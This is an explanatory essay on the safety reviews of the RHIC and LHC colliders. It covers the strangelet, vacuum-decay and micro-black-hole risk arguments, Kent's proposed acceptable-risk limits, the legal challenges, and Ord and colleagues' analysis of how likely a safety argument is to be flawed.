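Kent converted the bounds into expected deaths by multiplying them by the six billion people then alive. The supernova bound of 2 × 10<sup>−8</sup> gives 120 deaths, and the most conservative bound in the revised Brookhaven review, 10<sup>−5</sup>, gives 60,000. These are upper bounds, and Kent stresses that the true risk may well be zero. But he argues that officials would never have approved RHIC if they had known it would kill exactly 120 people, so a bound that allows an equally bad risk cannot by itself justify the experiment.

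De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. It would be absurd to treat the resulting 120 deaths as a forecast, but Kent was asking whether the bound on the probability was low enough to make every other argument unnecessary, and it is hard to see how it could be.

After hearing from Kent, Busza and colleagues tightened their calculations, removed the word "comfortable" and said that they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. Kent thought this was an adequate scientific response but a poor public one. As he understood it, the government had approved RHIC partly on the strength of the first version, and Brookhaven's website still linked to that version in April 2003. Kent also made an error, giving the original figure of 1 in 10,000 as 1 in 5,000. Years later Johnson could not reproduce the number, and Kent corrected it in 2015.

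### The case from theory alone

Busza and colleagues maintained that the theoretical arguments were enough without the bounds, since several of those arguments would have to be wrong at once for RHIC to be dangerous. They relied on theory only where it left a margin of many orders of magnitude. They also pointed out that finding a way around a bound does not make a dangerous strangelet any more likely.

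This is a fair answer, and probably the best reason to think that RHIC was safe. A worst-case bound ignores most of what physicists know about strangelets, so a weak bound is not a sign of danger. Kent did not dispute the theory, but he objected that Brookhaven had originally made a different case in public, and he doubted that scientists' usual standards were strict enough. An idea with a 1% chance of being right is usually not worth pursuing in ordinary research, but even a one-in-a-million chance that an experiment will destroy the Earth is alarming. Nobody had said how likely the theoretical arguments were to be wrong. They are also less independent than they look, because they all rely on approximations to the same theory of the forces between quarks.

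Experiments agreed with the theory but could not replace the bounds. Armstrong, Barish and colleagues sampled about 30 billion of the most head-on collisions at lower energy and found no strangelets (*Search for Strange Quark Matter Produced in Relativistic Heavy Ion Collisions*). At RHIC itself, the STAR Collaboration searched 61 million collisions and could only set upper limits, the lowest around one strangelet in ten million collisions (*Strangelet Search in AuAu Collisions at 200 GeV*). At that rate, RHIC could still have made hundreds in its planned ten years. However, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) uses other RHIC data to strengthen the argument that such a hot collision cannot produce anything cold enough to be a stable strangelet.

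### A limit of 10<sup>−15</sup> a year

How low should the bound have been? Compton had apparently been willing to accept three in a million in wartime, but Kent could find no serious study of the question, so he started from British policy on radiation. The National Radiological Protection Board required the yearly risk of serious harm from a nuclear waste site to stay below 10<sup>−5</sup>, and wanted efforts to reduce it to continue until it was below 10<sup>−6</sup>. Since the accidents in question would typically kill fewer than ten people, Kent took the policy to mean that a yearly risk above 10<sup>−6</sup> of killing about five people is unacceptable. Killing six billion is at least a billion times worse, so the acceptable risk limit should be at least a billion times lower:

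10<sup>−6</sup> × 5 ÷ (6 × 10<sup>9</sup>) ≈ 10<sup>−15</sup> a year.

Using the Board's firm limit instead of its target would give 10<sup>−14</sup> a year. Counting future people changes the figure far more. If ten billion people at a time, each living a century, could inhabit the Earth for another billion years, its destruction would mean the loss of 10<sup>17</sup> lives, and Kent's limit would fall to 10<sup>−22</sup> a year.

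Kent's limit, a yearly risk of 10<sup>−15</sup> of killing everyone, is an expected loss of six millionths of a life a year, or one death in about 170,000 years. No road, hospital or power station comes close to meeting it, though the comparison is a little unfair because people accept many everyday risks in return for benefits, and Kent meant his limit for global catastrophes. Spaceflight is a better test. In 1999 NASA flew Cassini, a probe carrying plutonium, past the Earth on its way to Saturn. According to Johnson, NASA put the chance of an accident at less than one in a million and predicted about 5,000 deaths if it happened. The expected loss was therefore at most about 0.005 lives, around 800 times what Kent's limit would allow in a year.

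Activities with no plausible way of causing extinction presumably meet the limit, but nobody could demonstrate it. NASA had put the chance that a software error would send Cassini off course at 3 in a trillion. Weeks after the fly-by, it lost another spacecraft at Mars because some of the software used English units instead of metric ones. If estimates like this are unreliable, almost nothing complicated can be shown to have a risk as low as 10<sup>−15</sup>. RHIC's bound on vacuum decay easily meets the limit. Its supernova bound on strangelets misses by a factor of two million unless iron collisions at lower energy count. If they count, the bound meets the limit, but relying on it requires almost perfect certainty that they do.

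Kent expected people to call the limit utopian. He replied that regulators already use limits of one in a million, and that more theoretical work and a cautious series of smaller experiments could have lowered the bounds on RHIC's risk considerably. He partly accepted the complaint that he had left out the benefits of research. But benefits can only make a risk worth taking, not negligible, and Brookhaven had not appealed to them.

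Officials at Brookhaven and CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, had discussed a looser standard, under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction by an asteroid, about 10<sup>−9</sup> a year. Kent objected to this "asteroid test" because an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that far more die of natural causes. His own figure is too strict to be practical for most activities, but it shows how far the physicists' safety standard was from the one governments apply to nuclear waste.

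### Limits and assessors chosen beforehand

Kent cared more about when people set the limit than about its exact value. If they wait until they know what limit an experiment can meet, they will be tempted to call that limit acceptable. He wanted society to agree on limits in advance, and scientists to find out well before an experiment whether they could guarantee them. He also wanted people with no stake in the experiment to take part in the debate.

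The Brookhaven reviewers had a stake in the collider. Richard Posner, an American federal judge, observed that each of them either planned to take part in the RHIC programme or wanted its results for his own theoretical work. In August 1999, before the panel reported, Jaffe told a student newspaper about the director's difficulty when "someone raises an absurd safety question". Dar and colleagues wrote from CERN, which planned similar experiments. Kapusta, also a physicist, defends the panel, arguing that its members had not been close collaborators and that physicists relish challenging each other's calculations.

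This has some merit, since Dar and colleagues found the gap in the lunar argument. But outsiders contributed too. Busza and colleagues thank two of them, Kent and Walter Wagner, for help with the problem of short-lived strangelets. Wagner was one of the readers whose letters to *Scientific American* had started the affair.

Francesco Calogero, an Italian physicist, proposed making such criticism a formal job. One team would assess the risk as objectively as it could, and another would try to prove that the experiment was dangerous. Kent wrote his paper on the loopholes much as a member of the second team would. A determined critic can always find one more loophole, as Dar and colleagues complained, so this arrangement probably needs a stopping point agreed beforehand.

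Johnson found no sign that any of this criticism had affected Brookhaven. The laboratory went on to collide copper and uranium as well as gold, increased the collision rate many times over and extended the ten-year programme. When Johnson wrote in 2016, there had been no new safety assessment. *RHIC Team Receives Prestigious DOE Secretary Achievement Award* (Brookhaven National Laboratory, 2026) calls the programme a "25-year exploration". The original bounds covered only 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> collisions, so every extra collision weakened them. When Johnson asked about the changes in 2014, Brookhaven physicists replied that the collisions so far had caused "no issue", but by the physicists' own account a dangerous strangelet could sit inside the Earth for years before anyone noticed.

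## The Large Hadron Collider and the black-hole safety argument

The Brookhaven review of 1999 dismissed the risk from black holes and called a collider powerful enough to be even remotely dangerous "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. Johnson (2009) describes in *The Black Hole Case* how that assurance no longer held within two years. By then CERN was building the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring under the border between France and Switzerland. It was to collide protons at 14 teraelectronvolts (TeV, or trillion electronvolts), seven times the energy of its nearest rival.

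The Brookhaven review had assumed that space has three dimensions. Some physicists think it has more, curled up so small that nobody has noticed them. Gravity would spread into all of them, which would explain why it is so weak at everyday distances. At distances smaller than the extra dimensions, it would be much stronger. With three dimensions, halving the distance between two objects makes their gravitational attraction 4 times stronger, but with two extra dimensions it becomes 16 times stronger. After enough halvings, gravity could become strong enough for two colliding quarks to form a black hole at the LHC's energy.

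In 2001 Steven Giddings, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, suggested that the LHC might make one black hole every second. Physicists hoped to see these black holes, since they would reveal the extra dimensions, and expected them to be harmless. Stephen Hawking had argued in 1974 that black holes give off radiation and lose mass, and that the smallest ones do so fastest. CERN's 2003 safety report relied on this effect to conclude that any black holes would vanish at once.

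But the safety of the Earth now seemed to depend on a single effect, Hawking radiation, which nobody had ever observed. The mathematician Adam Helfer argued in 2003 that its derivation rested on dubious assumptions. A year later William Unruh, who had helped to establish the effect, wrote with Ralf Schützhold that whether real black holes emit the radiation "remains an open question". Unruh later complained that the LHC's critics had missed his point, and said that physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate.

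### Decay and electric charge

Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, a CERN theorist, set out to build a safety argument that would hold even if black holes produced at the collider did not evaporate. *Astrophysical Implications of Hypothetical Stable TeV-Scale Black Holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) presents the argument in layers, and each layer after the first applies if the one before it fails.

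Giddings and Mangano first gave reasons to expect any black hole produced at the collider to decay. Several derivations of Hawking radiation avoid the doubtful steps in the original derivation. More generally, in quantum mechanics a heavy object decays into lighter ones unless a conservation law forbids it, and no such law would prevent the decay of a black hole made from ordinary particles. It should decay in about 10<sup>−27</sup> seconds. Giddings and Mangano considered this case very strong, but for the rest of the paper they assumed that such black holes do not decay.

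A stable black hole would usually be electrically charged, because the quarks that formed it are charged. Electric forces slow any charged particle as it passes through matter. If the LHC could make such black holes, cosmic rays must have been making them for billions of years. The Earth would have stopped those up to about 7 TeV, and the Sun would have stopped those well above 100 TeV. Both still exist, so charged black holes are no danger.

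A black hole might lose its charge through the Schwinger mechanism, in which a very strong electric field creates pairs of charged particles. This mechanism rests on much the same quantum principles as Hawking radiation. For a black hole to be both stable and neutral, Hawking radiation would have to fail while the Schwinger mechanism worked. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which this happens. They could not strictly rule it out, because Hawking radiation involves the horizon, the boundary from which nothing should escape, while the Schwinger mechanism works outside it.

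The simple cosmic-ray argument would fail for neutral black holes because of the same gap that Dar and colleagues had found in the lunar argument about strangelets. A neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving at nearly the speed of light, so it would pass through the Earth after colliding with roughly one particle. A few made in the LHC's head-on collisions might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold them. The Earth's survival is therefore no evidence that neutral black holes are harmless, and the question becomes what a trapped one would do.

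### Growth in the Earth and in dead stars

A microscopic black hole would do very little at first. It would be far smaller than a proton, and to swallow an atomic nucleus it would have to pull harder than the electric forces holding the nucleus in place. Its rate of growth depends mainly on the crossover scale, the distance at which gravity changes from its strong short-range form to the ordinary weak one. Physicists measure such distances in ångströms, each a ten-billionth of a metre, or roughly the size of an atom.

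If the crossover is below about 200 ångströms, the black hole can attract anything beyond it only through ordinary gravity, which is extremely weak for so light an object. The black hole would take longer to grow than the roughly five billion years the solar system has left. If the crossover is larger, the strong form of gravity reaches across hundreds of atoms, and the black hole might destroy the Earth much sooner.

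For the larger crossovers, Giddings and Mangano turned to white dwarfs, burnt-out stars that pack the mass of the Sun into a ball the size of the Earth. A sufficiently heavy white dwarf would stop the fast neutral black holes that pass through planets. A black hole would grow about 19,000 times faster there than in the Earth. For any crossover above about 15 ångströms, the black hole would destroy the star within millions of years, yet astronomers know of suitable white dwarfs more than a billion years old.

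The two ranges overlap. Below 200 ångströms growth is too slow to matter, above 15 the white dwarfs show that such black holes don't exist, and in between both arguments apply. Either figure could be wrong by a factor of ten without opening a gap. The results for different numbers of dimensions, counting time as one, are as follows:

| Dimensions | Shortest time to consume the Earth | What should have happened to stars |
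|---|---|---|
| 5 (largest crossover that experiments allowed) | About 300,000 years | White dwarfs destroyed within a few thousand years |
| 6 | Tens of thousands of years | White dwarfs destroyed within a few thousand years |
| 7 | 6 to 80 billion years | White dwarfs destroyed within about 80 million years |
| 8 or more | About 100 billion years | Neutron stars destroyed about ten million years after capture |

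Wherever they were uncertain, Giddings and Mangano chose the assumption that was worst for their own case, so that a black hole would grow as fast as possible in the Earth and as slowly as possible in a star. They treated the Earth's rock and iron as a fluid that falls freely into the black hole, and assumed that the black hole absorbs every nucleus it captures. Nobody knows exactly how a black hole would grow near the crossover, so they gave it the longest plausible reach in the Earth and the shortest in a white dwarf.

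They also assumed that the most energetic cosmic rays were all iron nuclei, although the evidence increasingly suggested lighter ones. An iron nucleus divides its energy among 56 protons and neutrons, so it makes far fewer black holes than a single proton with the same energy. Even with this assumption, a white dwarf would have trapped more than 5,000 black holes in ten million years. With a still more pessimistic assumption about how much of the collision energy goes into the black hole, it would have trapped over 100 in 50 million years.

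A single trapped black hole would have been enough to destroy a white dwarf. If a star was expected to trap 100, the chance that it trapped none is less than one in 10<sup>43</sup>. The white dwarfs therefore cannot have survived by luck, as the Moon could have under the weaker strangelet bounds. The argument could still be wrong because of a mistake in the physics or the calculation, and Ord and his co-authors tried to estimate the chance of such a mistake that same year.

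A white dwarf counts as evidence only if it is heavy enough to stop the black holes and has a weak magnetic field. A strong field makes cosmic rays radiate away their energy before they reach the star. Giddings and Mangano listed eight white dwarfs that met these conditions, with ages from about 100 million to 2.5 billion years, though astronomers disagreed about the mass of the oldest.

Neutron stars are dense enough to stop any black hole made by a cosmic ray, but their strong magnetic fields keep cosmic rays from reaching them with enough energy to make one. Some neutron stars, though, have an ordinary companion star. A cosmic ray could hit the companion and make a neutral black hole, which would cross the magnetic field unhindered and strike the neutron star. This argument adds useful support but is less certain, because it depends on at least some of the cosmic rays being light nuclei.

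The layers are not fully independent, since the growth times in the Earth and in the stars come from the same theory. This is mostly an advantage. If black holes grew ten times faster than calculated, they would destroy white dwarfs faster too, so a critic has to find something that would endanger the Earth but not the stars.

### Plaga's objections

The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga tried to do this within seven weeks of the paper's release. He used a model by Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms to argue that a black hole might grow quickly in the Earth without having the same effect on a white dwarf. He said such a black hole might release as much energy each second as 12 megatons of TNT. Giddings and Mangano replied that he had applied a formula inconsistently, which he denied. Casadio and Harms, with Sergio Fabi, later drew on their own earlier work to argue against any catastrophe at the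 LHC.

Plaga also questioned the assumption that a black hole must have at least three times the Planck mass, the energy at which gravity becomes strong in these theories. Physicists cannot reliably predict how anything lighter would behave, and he thought it might pass through a white dwarf. Johnson found no reply from CERN to this second objection. Plaga did identify a gap in the argument from the stars, although a dangerous black hole would still have to be stable, electrically neutral and quick to grow.

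CERN's public statements barely allowed for such gaps. Giddings and Mangano had concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". CERN's own safety group, whose five members all worked in its theory division, restated this as "no conceivable danger", and its Scientific Policy Committee spoke of "excluding any possibility" of danger. Johnson is right that the claims grew stronger without any new evidence. He is wrong to accuse the committee of inventing an argument from the Sun's survival, because Giddings and Mangano did use the Sun to rule out charged black holes.

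### The lawsuits and the problem of expert evidence

Opponents went to court in several countries. A Swiss court dismissed their case because a treaty gives CERN immunity. In Germany, a plaintiff sued to make the government use its CERN membership to prevent full-power operation, lost, and appealed to the Federal Constitutional Court. The European Court of Human Rights sent a short e-mail refusing to order a halt, without giving reasons.

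Walter Wagner, who had helped start the alarm over RHIC, and Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii under an American law that requires environmental reviews of major federal projects. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the suit in 2008 because the United States had too small a part in the LHC for the law to apply. She added that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists". As of late 2009, when Johnson was writing, no court had considered whether the collider was safe.

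He doubts that a judge could have decided. An American court can hear a request for an urgent injunction within ten days. John Ellis, a member of CERN's safety group, seemed to think that even well-educated physicists from other fields might not follow Giddings and Mangano's paper. A judge would have to rely on experts, but CERN said that half the world's particle physicists came there for their research, and an expert who testified against the LHC would risk their career. Physicists also remembered the Superconducting Supercollider, a larger American machine that Congress cancelled in 1993 after spending $2 billion. Its supporters blamed the cancellation partly on physicists' failure to stand together.

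The usual tests of expert evidence don't help much. American judges ask whether a theory is testable, but here the test is the experiment that the plaintiffs want to stop. Judges also ask whether other scientists generally accept the theory. If particle physicists had generally thought the LHC dangerous, they would not have built it, so anyone who sues will hold a minority view. A court that treated general acceptance as decisive would let the field judge its own safety.

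Calculating the expected loss doesn't settle the matter either. The expected loss is zero if "no risk of any significance" means zero risk, but infinite if it means one in a trillion and the end of the world counts as an infinite loss. Using finite values hardly helps, because the result depends so much on which values are chosen. Posner, the judge who criticised the Brookhaven panel, had estimated that RHIC would be a net loss to society of $100 million. Johnson raised Posner's guess at the yearly benefits from $250 million to $350 million, lowered the value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000, and got a net gain of $1.1 billion.

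The physicists answered that at some point people should trust those who understand the subject. Professional bodies in the United States and Britain endorsed CERN's review. Some physicists were less polite, and Ellis called the critics "nuts". A better answer would have been that much of the evidence comes from astronomers who measured the masses, ages and magnetic fields of white dwarfs and had no reason to favour the LHC. A court could have asked astronomers about those measurements. But it would still have needed particle physicists to say how many black holes cosmic rays make and whether a star would stop them, so this would only have reduced Johnson's problem.

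### Years of collisions and a 100 TeV collider

In August 2008 Ellis told colleagues that the best way to end the argument was to get the LHC working, and that within weeks they would know the safety group was right. Soon afterwards an electrical fault tore part of the machine from its anchors, and the first collisions were delayed until late 2009. CERN planned to initially run the machine at no more than half its design energy. Plaga had asked for a gradual increase in energy as a precaution, and the accident led to something similar.

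Ellis was wrong about what a successful start would prove. In the scenarios that Giddings and Mangano could not dismiss on the basis of slow growth alone, a black hole would need at least tens of thousands of years to consume the Earth. A decade or two without trouble is almost no evidence against those scenarios. It does count against faster disasters, such as Plaga's explosion. It also counts against the estimate by Otto Rössler, a chaos theorist, that the Earth might have little more than five years after the first full-energy collisions. The selection effect weakens the evidence even in these cases.

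The LHC's measurements are more useful evidence of safety than the fact that the world has survived. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, reported that the collider had found no hint of new physics, and that its searches for extra dimensions had raised the lower limit on the Planck mass from about 1 TeV in 2008 to 3.5 TeV. If a black hole needs three times the Planck mass, the LHC would have to put at least 10.5 of its 14 TeV into one. If it needs five times, as Sokolov and Pshirkov assumed, the minimum is 17.5 TeV, so the LHC cannot make any. Plaga's objection about lighter black holes applies here too, but the searches have still made the whole scenario less likely.

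Sokolov and Pshirkov found that the safety argument only partly covers a proposed 100 TeV collider. Cosmic rays energetic enough to match the new machine are much rarer than those that match the LHC. The collider could also make black holes in theories with a higher Planck mass, where they interact more weakly with matter and can pass through a white dwarf. The study focused on six dimensions because black holes take too long to grow with more than six, and five would require very finely tuned assumptions.

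The argument still rules out stable charged black holes, because it needs only about 15 in every million of the relevant cosmic rays to be protons, and observations show that the real share is higher. For neutral black holes, the argument from white dwarfs works only if the Planck mass is below 7.3 TeV, but the collider could make black holes if the Planck mass is as high as about 14 TeV. Between those values, a white dwarf might not have trapped even one black hole in a billion years, so its survival is not evidence that neutral black holes are safe.

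This loophole is narrow. The black holes would still have to be stable and neutral, and by the study's own formulas, one would take more than two million years to consume the Earth. Sokolov and Pshirkov add that even if unknown physics kept the smallest black holes from radiating, a growing one would soon be heavy enough for ordinary Hawking radiation to begin, and would then lose mass faster than it gained it. Better data on cosmic rays and neutrinos, or the discovery of old neutron stars near the centre of the galaxy, could close the loophole without relying on Hawking radiation.

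They also found a flaw in Giddings and Mangano's earlier estimate of how many black holes the Earth would trap. The estimate assumed that all of them had the lowest possible mass, which in the new study's case would miss 30% to 50% of those trapped. The mistake did not affect the conclusion about the LHC, because the main argument already assumed that the Earth would trap some. But it was an optimistic simplification in a paper that had tried to make only pessimistic ones, and no one pointed it out in print for eight years.

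## The chance that a safety argument is wrong

Giddings and Mangano's mistake was harmless, but a different one might not have been. Soon after their 2008 paper, Ord and colleagues asked how likely such an argument is to contain a serious flaw, and how much that possibility should add to the estimated risk.

### From one in a billion to one in a million

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly, this is the chance of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. The report can guard against an error in one part of the argument, for example by proving the same point in two ways. But it can't fully allow for the whole argument being wrong, because that would take a further argument, which could also be wrong.

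Let X stand for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound". Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|¬A) × P(¬A),

where the upright bar means "given that" and ¬ means "not". P(¬A) is the probability of argument failure, the event that the argument contains a serious flaw. The formula follows from the basic rules of probability, so any dispute has to be about the numbers that go into it.

Ord and his co-authors suppose that the report's argument looks very solid, with only a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure. They also suppose that a catastrophe would be unlikely even if the argument failed, and put that chance at one in a thousand too. Then

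P(X) = 10<sup>−9</sup> × 0.999 + 10<sup>−3</sup> × 10<sup>−3</sup> ≈ 10<sup>−6</sup>.

The risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the second term. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the argument had been wrong. The same reasoning applies when an expert calls a disaster impossible, as Bethe did with the ignition of the atmosphere. The first term is then zero, but the second remains because the expert could be wrong.

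The second term is a floor. However small the report's figure, the risk can't be lower than P(X|¬A) × P(¬A). This floor is a product, and people sometimes drop half of it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal paper, supposes a one-in-10 or one-in-100 chance that the LHC's safety assessment is in error, and concludes that the ceiling on the risk is mostly this chance of error. As a ceiling that is correct, since the worst a flaw could mean is certain disaster. But it would be a bad mistake to read it as an estimate, which even at one in 100 would imply 65 million expected deaths. With the one-in-a-billion report and a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure, the result depends on the other half of the product as follows:

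| Chance of catastrophe if the argument has failed | Overall probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Certain | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

Correcting for the chance that a safety argument is wrong matters only when the reported probability is tiny. Adding one in a million to the 3% chance of the asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting the Earth, for example, would have made almost no difference.

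### Theory, model and calculation

Risk analysts usually separate doubts about a model from doubts about the numbers they feed into it. Ord and colleagues find this too crude, because it leaves out arithmetical slips and failures of the underlying theory. They ask instead whether the theory is adequate (T), whether the model is adequate (M) and whether the calculations are correct (C):

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C).

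When predicting an asteroid's path, the theory is a theory of gravity, the model specifies which bodies to include and where they are, and the calculation works out the orbits. A theory only has to be accurate enough for the purpose, so Newton's is often good enough even though it isn't strictly true. The model's chance of being adequate depends on the theory, but the calculation can be correct even if the theory is wrong.

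Their example of a failed theory is Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth. Kelvin, the leading British physicist of the late nineteenth century, assumed that the planet had started out molten and had been cooling from the surface inwards. The older such a body is, the more slowly its temperature rises with depth. He used measurements of that rise to calculate an age between 24 million and 400 million years, and later settled on about 20 million. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. Ord and his co-authors give the usual explanation, that Kelvin didn't know about the heat from radioactivity.

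That explanation is wrong, according to American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (2007). In 100 million years, heat can escape by conduction only from roughly the outer 100 kilometres of the Earth, so including radioactive heat would hardly have changed Kelvin's answer. His real mistake was to treat the Earth as rigid. Hot rock flows very slowly and carries heat upwards, which can keep the layers near the surface warm for billions of years. John Perry, a former assistant of Kelvin's, pointed this out in 1895, eight years before anyone measured the heat from radioactivity.

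This was a failure of the model, as Ord and his co-authors define it, because the theory of heat was sound but Kelvin's assumptions about the planet were wrong. His estimate for the Sun is a better example of a failed theory. Nuclear fusion was unknown, so gravity seemed the only plausible source of so much energy, and he calculated that the Sun could have shone for no more than 100 million years.

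Ord and his co-authors use Castle Bravo as their example of a failed model. The United States exploded this hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954. Its designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The usual explanation is that the designers had overlooked the reactions of lithium-7, the more common of the two forms of lithium in the fuel.

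This explanation is also wrong. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, report that modern computer codes at Los Alamos show only a small contribution from lithium-7. At their request, the rival weapons laboratory at Livermore checked with its own codes and got similar results. The designers may have misjudged how materials behave under extreme conditions, but Bates and Chadwick think the reason may never be fully understood. The experts behind Castle Bravo still got an important number wrong by a factor of two, but nobody can say for certain which part of their argument failed.

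The unexpected yield was also less to blame for the accident than people suppose. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) found in *Castle Bravo* that the scientists running the test had asked the designers for a maximum possible yield as well as a best estimate, and that the maximum allowed for 15 megatons. The scientists planned the safety of their own personnel around that maximum, which may have saved lives. But fallout would have reached the inhabited atolls even at the expected yield, because the cloud would have been nearly as large. The planners had marked out a sector 500 miles long where fallout might be dangerous and made sure it contained no inhabited islands. About 665 islanders received excessive doses anyway, because the planners had allowed for a larger yield but were wrong about where the fallout would go.

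Errors of calculation are easier to identify. A simple search procedure in the standard libraries of Java, a widely used programming language, contained a bug that took nine years to find because it appeared only with very long lists. Software with such a bug can pass every ordinary test and still fail in the extreme cases that a risk assessment is meant to cover.

### Evidence on how often arguments fail

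Ord and his co-authors roughly estimate P(¬A), the chance that an argument is wrong, from the rate at which papers are retracted. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in MEDLINE, a large database of biomedical research. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal's papers were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals. Most retractions were for honest mistakes. Since many flawed papers are never retracted, Ord and his co-authors treat these figures as a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws.

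Ord and his co-authors estimate the error rate for simple arithmetic partly from hospitals, where staff have every reason to be careful and still get about 1% to 2% of doses wrong. A sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors in about 11% of the statistical results. Ord and his co-authors conclude that a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake per simple calculation is not unreasonable. Dar and colleagues' argument about strangelets takes around 30 steps. Even if each step had only a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, while the risk they were trying to bound was 2 × 10<sup>−9</sup> a year.

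These rates are a weak guide to a collider safety report. Drug charts and biomedical papers are not much like theoretical physics, and most of the errors in the 11% were slips in rounding or copying, which need not change a conclusion. A commenter on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog post *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events* (2009) also objected that the LHC papers had received far more scrutiny than an average paper. But scrutiny doesn't catch everything. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) cites a study of physicists' measurements of constants such as the speed of light. For more than a century, physicists had been overconfident about the accuracy of their results, although rivals were constantly checking them.

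Both RHIC safety papers also contained mistakes, and Johnson argued in 2009 that people should therefore take seriously the possibility of an undiscovered mistake in Giddings and Mangano's paper. The evidence is good enough to reject a claim that a long argument has only a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong, but not to distinguish a chance of 1 in 100 from 1 in 10,000.

### The selection effect in the collider argument

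The best example of a flaw in this field is the selection effect in Busza and colleagues' argument about vacuum decay. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005) that even if vacuum decay destroyed a typical region of the universe every 10,000 years, the survivors would see no sign of it.

Astronomers can largely avoid this problem for strangelets and black holes by looking at other planets and very old stars. But they could not see vacuum decay destroy a star before the decay reached them too.

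Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the date at which the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If regions are destroyed at random and last for an average time τ, the chance that a region survives until time t is e<sup>−t/τ</sup>. If τ is short, very few regions last long enough to contain a planet that formed as late as the Earth, and nearly all observers should live on planets that formed much earlier. They combined this with an estimate of when habitable planets formed, and found that if τ were less than 1.1 billion years, fewer than one observer in a thousand would live on a planet that formed at least as late as the Earth. They therefore concluded with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes strike a given place less than about once in a billion years.

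Tegmark and Bostrom took from the Brookhaven review that nature would trigger these disasters at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would. Dividing 10<sup>−9</sup> by 1,000 gives an upper bound of 10<sup>−12</sup> a year on the risk from accelerators. The correction depends on assumptions about when planets formed and how to reason from one's own place in history. It also applies only to disasters that nature could cause without human help. They say it doesn't cover engineered microbes, for example.

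Ord and his co-authors stress that RHIC had been running for five years before anyone fixed this gap. The flaw was real but made little difference to the conclusion. The bound of 10<sup>−12</sup> is a thousand times looser than Kent's limit of 10<sup>−15</sup> a year only because the factor of 1,000 was so cautious. Busza and colleagues had in effect assumed that natural collisions had caused at most about one vacuum decay, while Tegmark and Bostrom's limit would allow about a dozen over the age of the universe. On a rough calculation, the original bound of 2 × 10<sup>−36</sup> therefore becomes only about ten times weaker and is still far below Kent's limit.

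### A limit of 1,000 expected deaths

Ord and his co-authors didn't try to calculate the risk from the LHC. They asked what someone would have to believe in order to accept it. If the highest acceptable number of expected deaths is L, then

6.5 × 10<sup>9</sup> × P(X|¬A) × P(¬A) ≤ L.

For illustration, they set L at 1,000, so the product of the two probabilities must be below about 1.5 × 10<sup>−7</sup>. They then assumed, generously in their view, that the safety argument had only a one-in-10,000 chance of serious error, which means P(X|¬A) would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it "overly bold" to accept that bound without a substantive argument, and concluded that the safety report should not be the final word.

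But 0.15% is about one chance in 700, and it isn't obvious that the danger was ever that great. Even if Giddings and Mangano's paper contains a mistake, a disaster would still require extra dimensions and black holes that are stable, neutral and fast-growing.

The answer also depends on what counts as failure. A serious flaw somewhere in the paper is fairly likely, but the other layers of the argument would usually still hold. Failure of every layer is much less likely but far more dangerous. Ord and his co-authors use the probability of any serious error, but seem to judge the danger as if such an error would leave little of the argument intact.

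Their challenge is much harder to meet under a stricter limit. If the safety argument has the same one-in-10,000 chance of failure, Kent's limit would require P(X|¬A) to be below 10<sup>−11</sup> for a year of operation. A physicist might reasonably defend one in a thousand, or even one in a million, from general knowledge of the subject. But defending one in a hundred billion would itself require a safety argument, which could also be wrong.

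### Objections

Several critics replied that a flaw in a proof of safety is not evidence of danger. Randall, a commenter on Schneier's post, imagined publishing a paper to show that he wouldn't be impaled by a pink unicorn. If one paper in 10,000 is wrong, he argued, it doesn't follow that he has a 0.01% chance of being impaled. Physics World compared worries about a collider's "unknown unknowns" to Chicken Little announcing that the sky is falling because an acorn could have hit her.

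This is a good objection to anyone who treats the chance of a flaw as the risk. It doesn't refute the formula, which multiplies that chance by P(X|¬A), the probability of X if the argument is flawed. For the unicorn, that probability is practically zero.

Ord and his co-authors argue that when the reported probability of a disaster is extremely low, doubt about the argument behind it is more likely to raise the estimate than to lower it, because almost any other value is higher. Similarly, doubt lowers an estimate that is very high. Alexander (2010), in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, argues more generally that when a model makes an outcome almost certain, people should be less confident than the model's probability implies, because the model may be wrong. His example is an election forecast that puts the incumbent's chance of winning above 999,999,999 in a billion.

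The answer works less well for an upper bound than for an estimate. If a cautious bound is a million times higher than the estimated risk, a flaw in the argument could mean that the true risk is a thousand times higher than estimated, and it would still be below the bound.

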